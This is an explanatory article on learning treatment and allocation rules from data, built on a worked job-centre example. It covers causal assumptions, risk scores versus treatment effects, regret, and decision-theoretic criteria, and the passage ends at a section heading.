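# Learning treatment and allocation rules from data: welfare maximisation, causal estimates and predict-then-optimise

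## What it means to learn an allocation rule from data

Public bodies regularly decide who gets something that they cannot give to everyone or that does not help everyone, such as a place on a training course, a home visit, a medicine, a cash benefit or an inspection. Most of them keep records of whom they chose in the past and how those people fared. Learning an allocation rule means using such records to choose a function that takes a person's recorded characteristics and returns a yes or a no. Econometricians tend to call the subject treatment choice, and computer scientists call it policy learning. Both use "treatment" for whatever the body hands out, and "policy" often means "rule". The review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) traces the current line of econometric work to 2004, when the economist Charles Manski applied statistical decision theory, the study of how to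 make good decisions using a limited sample, to the subject.

### A job centre with four groups

Suppose a job centre has 400 unemployed people on its books, in four groups of 100, and can offer them a course. The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand.

| Group | Chance of a job within a year, no course | Chance with the course | Extra jobs if all 100 take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 5 |
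| B | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| C | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| D | 80% | 78% | −2 |

If nobody takes the course, 170 people find work. If everybody takes it, 205 do, a gain of 35. Leaving out group D raises the gain to 37.

Group D is in the example because courses can do harm. People in a classroom spend less time looking for work, and those who would soon have found a job anyway have the most to lose. Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2024), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, found in Swiss records of people unemployed in 2014 and 2015 that basic courses, such as training in how to apply for jobs, still lowered employment and earnings in the third year after the course began.

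If the centre has only 100 places, they produce 20 extra jobs when given to group B and 5 when given to group A. Serving the people most likely to stay unemployed first, as most risk scores would, gives the places to group A.

All of this is easy because the table has both columns. No real job centre has both.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Write $Y_i(1)$ for what happens to person $i$ with the course and $Y_i(0)$ for what happens to the same person without it, each equal to 1 if the person finds work within the year and 0 if not. These are the person's **potential outcomes**. The effect of the course on that person is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. With $T_i = 1$ for people who took the course and $T_i = 0$ for the rest, the centre's files hold only

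$$Y_i = T_i\,Y_i(1) + (1 - T_i)\,Y_i(0).$$

A woman in group B who took the course and found a job has $Y(1) = 1$. Her $Y(0)$ is 0 if the course got her the job and 1 if she would have found one regardless, and nothing in her file shows which. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland notes that someone who flicks a light switch on and off can be fairly sure of having seen both outcomes, but only by assuming that the bulb behaves the same from one minute to the next. A job seeker can't go back a year and try again. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, describe estimating an effect as a missing-data problem, because one of the two values is missing for every person.

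The way out is to ask about averages. The **treatment effect** for people with characteristics $x$ is

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,],$$

which the literature calls the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. In the example $\tau(A) = 0.05$, $\tau(B) = 0.20$, $\tau(C) = 0.12$ and $\tau(D) = -0.02$, and the average over all 400 people is 0.0875. An average difference equals a difference of averages, so people who took the course can supply one half of it and people who did not can supply the other. The price is some loss of detail. A gain of 20 jobs in group B could mean that the course helped 20 people and harmed nobody, or that it helped 35 and harmed 15. A rule that sees only the group cannot treat those people differently anyway.

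### How the past decisions came about

Whether the two halves fit together depends on who took the course. The **assignment probability**, or propensity score, is the chance that a person with given characteristics received the treatment in the data:

$$e(x) = \Pr(T = 1 \mid X = x).$$

Suppose that in past years the caseworkers favoured people far from work and sent 80% of group A on the course, 60% of B, 40% of C and 20% of D. On average, 41.2% of the 200 people on the course find work, against 54% of the 200 who were not sent. The course appears to lower people's chance of finding work by 13 percentage points, when it actually raises it by almost 9. The gap arises mostly because the caseworkers were more likely to send people with worse prospects.

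Comparing like with like repairs this. Inside group A, people on the course find jobs 5 points more often than people off it; inside B the gap is 20 points, and so on down the table. The repair relies on **unconfoundedness**,

$$(Y(0), Y(1)) \perp T \mid X,$$

meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. In the example, caseworkers may prefer group A to group D as strongly as they like, but within a group their choices must be as good as a lottery.

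Caseworkers often do not choose like that. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the case of an official who acts on a person's demeanour, which no database field records. Suppose half of group C seem keen to the caseworker. Without the course, the keen half have a 65% chance of a job and the other half 35%, and the course adds 12 points for everyone. If 32 of the 40 places in group C go to keen people, the files will show 71% of those on the course in work and 44% of the rest, an apparent effect of 27 points. This makes group C look better than group B, so a centre that relied on its files would give C the 100 places and get 12 extra jobs instead of a possible 20.

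**Overlap** is the condition that $0 < e(x) < 1$ for every kind of person. Theorists usually also assume a margin, $\kappa \le e(x) \le 1 - \kappa$, which the caseworkers' habits above satisfy with $\kappa = 0.2$. If they had never sent anyone from group D to the course, $e(D)$ would be 0, the files would contain no group D graduates, and the centre could not learn that the course harms this group. Eligibility rules often create such gaps.

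The last assumption, **no spillovers**, means that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment: $Y_i(t_1, \dots, t_{400}) = Y_i(t_i)$. It is easy to forget because the notation $Y_i(1)$ already builds it in. Rosenbaum and Rubin warned that it can fail when people compete for resources, and job seekers compete for vacancies. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in France in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*. For each of 235 local labour markets, they randomly chose what share of eligible young job seekers would get help finding work, from none to all, and then randomly chose who would get it. After eight months, the people who got help were more likely to hold a stable job. But the gains faded, and they came partly at the expense of eligible people who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit.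 If 8 of group B's 20 extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other people on the centre's books, the course would add only 12. Comparing people on and off the course in the same town would hide this, because each displaced job raises employment among those on the course and lowers it among those off it.

### Experiments and administrative records

If the centre runs an experiment and tosses a coin for each person, $e(x) = 0.5$ in every group, and unconfoundedness and overlap hold by design. Rosenbaum and Rubin note that the experimenter knows the assignment probabilities and knows that the recorded characteristics include everything that decided who got the treatment, while an analyst of ordinary records knows neither. The analyst can estimate the probabilities, but it is much harder to establish that the records include everything relevant, since no direct test of unconfoundedness exists.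 A coin toss does not remove spillovers, which is why the French team randomised the share of people treated in each market as well as who was treated.

The classic evidence of how much this difference matters comes from job training. In the 1970s an American programme, the National Supported Work demonstration, offered training to people with very poor job prospects and picked the participants by lottery. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the lottery's control group with people from national surveys, and found that the statistical methods of the day mostly could not recover the experiment's result. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise on the sample of men that later researchers have used most. In the experiment, training raised yearly earnings by \$1,794. Comparing the trained men directly with the men in one survey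 gives a loss of \$8,497, and with the men in another a loss of \$15,204. The survey men were older and better educated, and had earned several times as much before the programme started, so the comparison makes training look harmful, as it did in the job centre example with its 13-point "loss".

Adjusting for ten recorded characteristics helps a great deal, and with the first survey several modern methods come close to the experimental estimate of \$1,794. But an allocation rule needs more than an accurate average, because it depends on effects for particular kinds of people. In the experimental data, the estimated effects for participants' individual profiles ran from −\$236 to \$3,817. With the first survey as the comparison, they ran from −\$5,667 to \$7,102, and over a quarter of participants had a negative estimate. A rule that followed the survey estimates would have turned those participants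 away, though no estimate in the experimental data showed a loss of more than \$236. Dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group brought the two sets of estimates roughly into line, which is some evidence for taking overlap seriously, but it does not correct for unrecorded characteristics.

### Rules, welfare and regret

A **rule** is a function $\pi(x)$ that equals 1 if people with characteristics $x$ get the treatment and 0 if they do not. With unlimited places, the best rule for the job centre has $\pi(A) = \pi(B) = \pi(C) = 1$ and $\pi(D) = 0$.

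The **policy class** $\Pi$ is the set of rules the centre is willing to consider. Four groups with two choices each make 16 rules. A limit of 100 places, with groups kept whole, leaves five: nobody, or any single group. Practical limits can shrink the class much further. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) mention emergency medical staff who need a short decision tree they can apply in the field, and fairness requirements that forbid using some characteristics. Suppose the job centre's staff may ask only whether a person has worked in the past two years, and the answer separates A and B from C and D. Four rules remain, adding 0, 25, 10 and 35 jobs. The best of them is to treat everyone, which adds two fewer jobs than the best of the 16 rules.

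A simple allocation rule can give up a sizeable part of the possible gain. Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019), in *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, simulated reassigning Belgium's unemployed among training programmes to maximise each person's estimated gain. Time in employment over 30 months would have risen by up to 20%. A shallow decision tree, simple enough to print on a card, achieved about 70% of that improvement.

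The **welfare** of a rule is the average outcome in the population if the rule applied to everyone:

$$W(\pi) = E[\,Y(\pi(X))\,] = E[Y(0)] + E[\,\pi(X)\,\tau(X)\,].$$

Treatment effects matter so much here because the first term of the second form is the same whatever the centre does. This definition counts every job equally, but the outcome can be changed, for example by subtracting the cost of treatment, as Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) note in *Who should be treated?*. If a place on the course costs a tenth of what a job is worth, group A's 5-point gain is worth less than the place costs, and the best rule treats only B and C.

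**Regret** is the welfare of the best rule in the class minus the welfare of the rule chosen:

$$R(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} W(\pi') - W(\pi).$$

| Places | Rule | People in work | Welfare | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Treat nobody | 170 | 42.5% | 9.25 points |
| Unlimited | Treat everyone | 205 | 51.25% | 0.5 points |
| Unlimited | Treat A, B and C | 207 | 51.75% | 0 |
| 100 | Treat A | 175 | 43.75% | 3.75 points |
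| 100 | Treat C | 182 | 45.5% | 2 points |
| 100 | Treat B | 190 | 47.5% | 0 |

Regret is measured against the best rule in the class. For the staff who may ask only one question, treating everyone has zero regret, because regret doesn't count the two jobs lost by restricting the class.

### From a sample to a rule

The table assumes that the centre knows the true chances. In practice it has only a sample, which can be misleading even when the coin toss was fair. Suppose the centre runs an experiment on its 400 people, with 50 in each group on the course and 50 off it. The usual normal approximation gives group D about a 40% chance of appearing to benefit. Group C will look better than group B a little more than one time in four, and a centre with 100 places would then lose 8 jobs. Regret therefore varies from sample to sample, and theorists usually judge a method by its average regret over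 many possible samples.

How much an error matters also depends on the decision. To treat everyone who benefits, the centre needs only the sign of each effect, but to fill 100 places it needs to know who has the largest effects. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Kreuter (2024) found this difference in *The Missing Link*, using German records of job seekers with simulated outcomes. When they trained a model on people unlike those it would later serve, it became much worse at choosing the small group who would gain most, but its ability to separate people who gain from those who do not declined far less.

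There are three main ways to learn a rule from data. An analyst can estimate the welfare of each rule in the policy class and pick the one with the highest estimate, which is called empirical welfare maximisation. An analyst can also estimate the treatment effect for each kind of person and give the places to the people with the largest estimates. Or the analyst can train a prediction model on the quality of the allocation it leads to, using a measure such as the SPO loss. At the job centre, this loss would be how many fewer people find jobs when places are allocated using the predictions instead of the true values.

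## Choosing what to estimate: risk, treatment effect or the rule itself

Before it picks a method, the job centre has to decide what to estimate. The obvious candidate is the **risk as observed**: among people with given characteristics, the share in the files who did not find work, whether or not they took the course. The centre could also estimate the **risk without treatment**, which is the share who would have stayed out of work if nobody had taken the course. It could estimate the treatment effect. Or it could learn the rule directly and never put a number on anybody's risk or gain. With $Y = 1$ for finding work, the two kinds of risk are

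$$r(x) = \Pr(Y = 0 \mid X = x), \qquad r_0(x) = \Pr(Y(0) = 0 \mid X = x).$$

Given how often the caseworkers sent each group on the course, and with enough files to ignore chance, the centre would find:

| Group | Risk as observed | Risk without the course | Effect of the course on the chance of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 90% | +5 points |
| B | 58% | 70% | +20 points |
| C | 45.2% | 50% | +12 points |
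| D | 20.4% | 20% | −2 points |

Both kinds of risk put group A first, but the treatment effect puts group B first. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024) compare such targets for public bodies in *Bridging the gap* and observe that the easier a target is to estimate, the more the body has to assume about how it relates to the decision.

| Target | Assumed in order to estimate it | Assumed in order to act on it |
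|---|---|---|
| Risk as observed | Future cases resemble past ones, and people get the treatment about as often as before | The body knows how benefit varies with risk |
| Risk without treatment | Untreated people show how similar treated people would have fared untreated, and every kind of person includes some untreated people | The body knows how benefit varies with risk, or it wants to serve need whatever the benefit |
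| Treatment effect | Unconfoundedness, overlap and no spillovers | The recorded outcome is what the body cares about, and it knows its costs |
| The rule itself | The same as for the treatment effect | The body has written down its aims, costs and limits before fitting, and staff will follow the rule |

Anyone with data on past outcomes can estimate the observed risk, even if the records do not show who was treated. Estimating the risk without treatment requires about half of what estimating the treatment effect requires, because it needs no data on treated people. An organisation can therefore estimate this risk before it launches a new programme.

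Sometimes a decision-maker needs to estimate only the risk without treatment. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of bail. A defendant in jail cannot offend again before trial, so detention lowers the chance of such an offence from the defendant's risk to zero, and ranking defendants by risk also ranks them by the size of the effect. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also discuss hotlines that receive reports of child abuse. The agency has a duty to investigate high-risk calls however likely the investigation is to succeed, so it needs to know the risk itself.

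### How past treatment distorts a risk score

The two risk columns in the job centre's table differ because some people in the files had already taken the course. If unconfoundedness holds, the relation between them is

$$r(x) = r_0(x) - e(x)\,\tau(x).$$

The observed risk is too low by the assignment probability times the treatment effect. For group B that is $0.6 \times 0.20$, or 12 percentage points. The error is largest for people who often received support and benefited greatly from it, so a body that relies on the score will tend to withdraw support from the people it was helping.

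Suppose the caseworkers had sent everyone in group B on the course and nobody in group C. The files would then show a 50% risk in both groups, and a model trained on them would give both the same score, although B's risk without the course is 70%. If the centre then gave B's places to someone else, B's unemployment would rise by 20 points, which the score would not have predicted. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that predictions of this kind stay valid only if the institution keeps deciding as it did before, or if the past treatments had little effect. The same two conditions follow from the formula, where either $e(x)$ must stay the same or $\tau(x)$ must be close to zero.

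The usual solution is to fit the model only on people who were not treated. This requires a record of who was treated, which public bodies often lack. It also requires overlap, which is missing in the extreme case just described because everyone in group B was treated.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

The best case for risk scores comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*. They imagine one official who must decide in a drought whether to pay for a rain dance, and another who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so its owner needs nothing more than a good forecast. Write $t$ for the decision, $Y$ for the outcome and $u(t, Y)$ for the payoff. Then

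$$\frac{du}{dt} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial u}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial t}}_{\text{causation}}.$$

For the umbrella, $\partial Y / \partial t = 0$, so the causal term drops out. The remaining term depends on $Y$, so the forecast matters. For the rain dance, $\partial u / \partial t = 0$, because dancing has value only through its effect on rain. A training course is much closer to the rain dance, since the centre runs it to change who finds work.

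Their real umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about \$15,000 and the recovery is painful and takes months, so it is wasted on a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues took 98,090 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly serves older people, who had the operation in 2010. They set aside deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused. Another 4.2% of the patients died between one and twelve months after it. Using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, they trained a model on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in that period, and these patients accounted for a tenth of all the futile operations. (The paper's text gives 56%, but only the 43.5% in its table fits with a tenth.)

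They then simulated giving the operations received by the riskiest 10% to eligible patients of middling risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would prevent 10,512 futile operations a year and free \$158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived through the year, almost four for every futile operation prevented.

The score works here because joint surgery probably has little effect on deaths after the first month. With $\tau(x)$ near zero for that outcome, it doesn't matter that every patient in the data had the surgery.

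The economist Susan Athey answered this argument in *Science* in 2017. As Chipman (2017) reports in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, Athey accepts that such models can find patients who should not have a new hip because they will soon die of something else, but says they do not solve the much harder problem of finding the patients who would benefit most. For example, two patients may both have a 3% risk of dying within the year, though one can barely walk and the other has an occasional ache. Athey also describes a firm that wanted to keep its customers and found that only half of those at high risk of leaving were also among those who responded best to its efforts.

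Athey's objection does not apply to the clearest cases, since no effect estimate is needed to see that a person with weeks to live should not spend them recovering from surgery. It does apply to the rest of the simulation, which counts an operation as worthwhile if the patient survives the year. The simulation therefore cannot show which eligible patients should get the freed places, or how much the 38,533 would lose by waiting. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the riskiest patients might also have the most to gain, and found that visits to a doctor for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. That is reassuring about ranking patients by risk, but it doesn't help to choose between patients with the same risk.

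Two of the same economists have since made a broader case for algorithms in public decisions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net cost to the government in each case. They see this as a reason to develop and carefully evaluate more algorithms, but they do not recommend that governments roll them out.

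### Wrong estimates and right decisions

Kleinberg's argument covers treatments that do not change the predicted outcome. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, defend risk scores and other faulty estimates even where the treatment does change it. They argue that a decision depends only on whether the effect lies above or below some threshold, so a more accurate estimate can lead to a worse decision. The course's true effect on group D is −2 points. If the centre estimates −12, it is off by 10 points but still keeps D off the course. If it estimates +1, it is off by only 3 points but puts D on a course that harms them.

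The same reasoning applies to confounding. If a place again costs a tenth of what a job is worth, the centre should treat a group only if its effect exceeds 10 points. Group C's true effect is 12. An experiment with 50 people on the course and 50 off it gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 10 points, so about 42% of the time the estimate falls below the threshold and leads to the wrong decision. Suppose the centre instead uses files in which caseworkers gave most of C's places to keen people, which give an estimate of 27 points. With enough files it will make the right decision nearly every time, because the bias is upward and the true effect is already above the threshold.

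Bias can just as easily lower the estimate. If the caseworkers had given 32 of the 40 places to the less keen half of group C, the estimated effect would be −3 points. The centre would then turn the group away, and more files would only make it more confident in that mistake. Fernández-Loría and Provost say that bias tends to help when it is strongest for people with large effects, as it may be when advertisers target likely buyers. A public service that gives places to people with worse prospects tends to make the treatment look less useful than it is. Without an experiment, an analyst will seldom know which situation applies. The 27-point estimate is harmless only while the centre has places for every group that clears the threshold.

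They claim that a model of outcomes can choose people to treat better than a model of effects can. They tested this on 13,979,592 internet users, of whom a random 85% had been eligible to see an advertisement. One decision tree estimated the advertisement's effect on purchases and similar actions. Another predicted those actions using only users from the other 15%, so it had no information on how anyone responds to advertising. Among users held back for testing, picking those with the highest predicted outcomes produced at least as many extra purchases as picking those with the highest estimated effects, whatever share of users was targeted.

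They say this can happen when outcomes and effects go together, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the body uses the predictions only to rank people. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) adds that the treatment must bring a net benefit to the people at the top of the ranking. The advertising data met all of these conditions. Customer retention often doesn't, because a reminder can prompt some customers to leave. The job centre wouldn't either, because the people with the lowest chance of a job gain 5 points and those with the highest chance lose 2.

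If only the decision matters, it also makes sense to fit the decision directly. Fernández-Loría and Provost report that models trained to pick the best music playlist for keeping people listening beat models trained to estimate the playlists' effects, even with more than half a billion observations. With unlimited data the difference should vanish, since perfect effect estimates lead to perfect decisions. But with limited data, a model trained to estimate every effect uses some of the data on distinctions that don't change anyone's treatment.

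Learning the rule directly also has a practical advantage for a public body. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that the analyst can use sex or ethnicity to correct for confounding while allowing only rules that ignore them. However, the body must state its whole objective in advance, and may have to refit the rule if the budget changes. A caseworker who makes the final decision may also find an estimated gain of 12 points more useful than a simple "yes". Direct learning still depends on the assumptions behind effect estimates. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) observes that most methods for learning decisions rely on these assumptions without always stating them, and treats effect estimation as a safeguard because it makes them explicit.

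### Austria's middle group

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how the Austrian public employment service used a model that predicted each job seeker's risk of long-term unemployment and sorted people into three groups. People at medium risk had priority for support, while those at high or low risk had only limited access to labour market programmes.

Using a risk score to put the middle first relies on a theory of treatment effects. It makes sense if people at low risk will find work anyway and people at high risk will not find it even with help. In the job centre example, the middle groups, B and C, gain most only because the example's effects rise and then fall with risk. The Austrian score alone cannot confirm that real programmes follow this pattern. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues object that the effect of such programmes often differs even between people with the same score. The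 Belgian simulations by Cockx and colleagues support this objection, since much of the gain came from matching people to particular programmes, and a single risk score contains no information about which programme suits whom.

Employment agencies are often unclear about why they want a risk score. Some staff may think early help works best for people at high risk, which is a claim about treatment effects that data could refute. Others may think those people deserve more help. On that view, the right target is the risk without treatment, and an agency would have no reason to give its riskiest clients less help.

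### Reminders to renew student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested both kinds of target on the same data. Students in the United States must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 sent reminders by text and email to randomly chosen community college students who had not renewed by February. The control group got only the college's usual emails. The two years together covered more than 53,000 students.

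In 2017, with 25,167 students split evenly, the reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. In 2018, with 40,638 students and 86% of them receiving reminders, the reminders raised the share from 38% to 50%. Athey and colleagues found no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone.

They then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university had been able to remind only half of the students. Nobody sent reminders according to these rules. Because chance had decided who got one, the researchers could estimate the result of each rule from students whose actual treatment happened to match it. They learned each ranking on nine tenths of the students and judged it on the remaining tenth, rotating through all ten parts. These are the results when the rules use only what the university knew before the semester:

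| Who gets a reminder | Share applying by the deadline | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0 |
| Half, least likely to apply first | about 38.5% | less than a third |
| Half, at random | about 40% | half |
| Half, largest estimated effect first | 41.2% | 68% |
| Half, effect computed from the predicted chance of applying | about 41.7% | 75% |
| Everybody | about 43.4% | all |

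Sending reminders first to the students most at risk of missing the deadline, as many services would, did worse than choosing students at random. Students who were unlikely to apply were also unlikely to change their minds because of a text message. Some had already dropped out, and those students responded less to the reminders.

The fourth rule in the table uses a causal forest, which averages many decision trees, each of which splits students into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. It clearly beat random choice. But when the university could remind a large share of students, reversing the risk score, so that the students most likely to apply were reminded first, did even better than the causal forest. This matches Fernández-Loría and Provost's advertising result. Before the experiment, starting with the most likely and starting with the least likely were both reasonable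 guesses, but starting with the least likely did worse than choosing at random.

The best rule combines a prediction with a small causal model. Athey and colleagues first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, and then assumed that a reminder adds the same amount $\beta$ to everyone's log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(Y = 1 \mid x, t)}{1 - P(Y = 1 \mid x, t)} = \alpha(x) + \beta t.$$

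Here $t$ is 1 with a reminder and 0 without. With $\beta = 0.25$, a reminder lifts a 37% chance of applying to 43%. A student with a 50% chance gains about 6 points, one with a 90% chance gains 2, and one with a 5% chance gains just over 1, so the reminders do most for students who are undecided. The Austrian service assumed the same pattern, but here the researchers had an experiment to check it against, and the students most likely to apply gained more than the least likely.

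The simple model won because even this large sample held little information about how the reminder's effect differed between students. The causal forest roughly identified who gained more, but its estimates of the size of the gains were unreliable. Predicting who will apply is much easier. In simulations based on the same students, Athey and colleagues varied how much the effect differed between students beyond what the simple model allows. The simple model still chose better when these differences were as large as those in the causal forest's estimates, but direct estimation of effects did best when they were three times as large. Halving the sample favoured the simple model further, and direct estimation then did better only when the differences were very large.

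## Choosing a standard for a good rule: regret, worst cases and priors

In the simulations on the student-aid data, the best method depended on how much the reminder's effect differed between students, which nobody knows when choosing a method. Every way of turning a sample into a rule does well in some possible worlds and badly in others. Statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald set out in a 1950 book, is a way of choosing between them despite this uncertainty.

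Wald judged procedures. A procedure is a function that takes whatever sample turns up and returns a decision, such as "put the group on the course if the trial shows a gain" or simply "never". Write $\theta$ for a **state**, meaning a full description of how the world might be, $S$ for the sample, and $\delta(S)$ for the decision, which is 1 to treat and 0 not to. The expected welfare of a procedure in a given state is

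$$W(\delta, \theta) = W_0(\theta) + \tau(\theta)\,\Pr\nolimits_\theta(\delta(S) = 1),$$

where $W_0(\theta)$ is welfare without the treatment and $\tau(\theta)$ is the treatment effect. The probability covers all the samples that the state could produce, so an analyst can work it out before collecting any data. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, a set of lectures, breaks Wald's method into steps. The planner lists the states that seem possible, and drops any procedure that some other procedure matches in every state and beats in at least one. Econometricians call the survivors admissible. The planner then needs a criterion for choosing among them, and Manski holds that there are reasonable criteria but no optimal one.

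### Three criteria on one table

Suppose the job centre is considering its course for a new group of 100 people. Without the course, 50 would find work. With it, either the course helps and 62 find work, or it harms and 42 do. A trial would show a gain 90% of the time if the course helps and 20% of the time if it harms. The table gives the expected number of people in work.

| Procedure | Course helps | Course harms | Worst case | Largest regret | Average at even odds |
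|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the course | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12 | 50 |
| Always use it | 62 | 42 | 42 | 8 | 52 |
| Follow the trial | 60.8 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 1.6 | 54.6 |
| Do the opposite of the trial | 51.2 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 10.8 | 47.4 |

Doing the opposite of the trial is inadmissible, because following the trial is better in both states. A planner who uses **maximin welfare** picks the procedure with the best worst case, which is never to use the course. A planner who uses **minimax regret** compares each procedure with the best decision in each state and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is to follow the trial. A **Bayesian** planner gives each state a probability, called a prior, and picks the procedure with the highest average welfare. That procedure is to follow the trial if the prior probability that the course helps is between about 13% and 84%, which includes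 even odds.

A bigger trial would not change the maximin choice. Even if a harmful course had only one chance in a thousand of passing, following the trial would have a worst case of 49.992, still below 50. More generally, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that if the treatment does not help in the worst state for the untreated, no procedure has a better worst case than never treating, whatever the data, because no procedure can beat never treating in that state. The statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 for this reason, and proposed minimax regret instead.

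Minimax regret also has a flaw, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose the centre cannot run a trial and must treat everyone or no one. The largest regret is 8 for treating everyone and 12 for treating no one, so the centre treats everyone. Then a ministry offers a wage subsidy as an alternative, which would put 40 people in work if the course helps and 62 if it harms. The largest regrets are now 20 for treating everyone, 12 for treating no one and 22 for the subsidy, so the centre treats no one, although it has learned nothing new about the course.

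### A positive estimate or a significant one

The table had two states, but a real effect can take any size. Suppose a trial gives an estimate $\hat\tau$ that is normally distributed around the true effect $\tau$ with standard error $s$, and the centre adopts the course if $\hat\tau > cs$. Its regret is the size of the effect times the probability of the wrong choice:

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \tau\,\Phi(c - \tau/s) & \text{if } \tau > 0 \\ |\tau|\,\Phi(-c - |\tau|/s) & \text{if } \tau < 0, \end{cases}$$

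where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If the centre adopts whenever the estimate is positive, then $c = 0$ and both lines become $|\tau|\,\Phi(-|\tau|/s)$. Regret is small for very small effects because a mistake does little harm, and for very large effects because the estimate almost never has the wrong sign. It peaks when the effect is about $0.75s$. The estimate then has the wrong sign about 23% of the time, so the worst-case regret is about $0.75s \times 0.227 = 0.17s$.

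If the centre adopts a course only if it passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, $c = 1.645$. The worst case is now a useful course with an effect of about $1.46s$, which the centre rejects 57% of the time. The regret is $1.46s \times 0.573$, or about $0.84s$, nearly five times as large.

| Adopt if the estimate exceeds | Worst regret from adopting a harmful course | Worst regret from rejecting a useful one |
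|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17s | 0.17s |
| 1.28s (10% test) | 0.019s | 0.64s |
| 1.645s (5% test) | 0.008s | 0.84s |
| 1.96s (2.5% test) | 0.004s | 1.03s |

No procedure has a worst-case regret below $0.17s$. A planner who believes the effect is equally likely to be $0.75s$ or $-0.75s$ can do no better than follow the sign of the estimate, which gives an average regret of $0.17s$. Every other procedure has at least that average regret under the same beliefs, and a procedure's worst-case regret is never smaller than its average regret. Wald showed that minimax procedures can generally be found this way, by looking for the prior that makes the problem hardest.

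In the job centre's group C, the course adds 12 jobs per 100 people, and a trial with 50 people on the course and 50 off it has a standard error of about 10 points. Following the sign of the estimate loses 1.4 of those 12 jobs on average, while the 5% test loses 8. The test does better in group D, where the course reduces employment by 2 jobs per 100 people. It loses less than 0.1 jobs on average there, against 0.8 for following the sign. The centre would need a trial about 24 times as large to bring the test's worst-case regret down to that of following the sign in the original trial.

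A planner can still have reasons to prefer the 5% test. Hirano and Porter (2006), in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules* (published in *Econometrica* in 2009), also consider a planner who attaches a fixed penalty to each kind of mistake, whatever the size of the effect. Their formula for the best threshold gives the 5% test when wrongly adopting a treatment is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. The ratio must be larger if regret depends on the size of the effect. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, weights the two kinds of regret differently, and the table implies that the planner would have to count harm from a bad treatment about 102 times as heavily as the loss of a good one to justify the 5% test.

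Costs do not justify the test, because the centre can subtract them from the effect and check whether the remainder is positive. Strategic behaviour might justify it. *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (Tetenov, 2012) considers people who propose an innovation, know more than the regulator about its quality, must pay for the trial, and gain from approval even if the innovation does harm. The maker of a worthless drug may not test it if the chance of approval is 5%, but probably would if the chance were 50%. This argument suits drug approval, where one-sided tests are official practice in the United States, as Manski notes. It has much less force for a job centre that runs a trial of its own course.

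Manski (2019), in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, argues that decision theory should replace hypothesis testing when the purpose of a trial is to choose a treatment. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* compared the two approaches using the designs of actual trials. Choosing the treatment with the better average outcome came much closer to the best possible results than choosing by test. A lack of statistical significance is therefore a poor reason for a public body to reject a programme with a positive estimated net benefit, if it must decide now and counts gains and losses equally. The comparison assumes an unbiased estimate and leaves out the option of extending the trial before deciding.

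### Rules for people who differ

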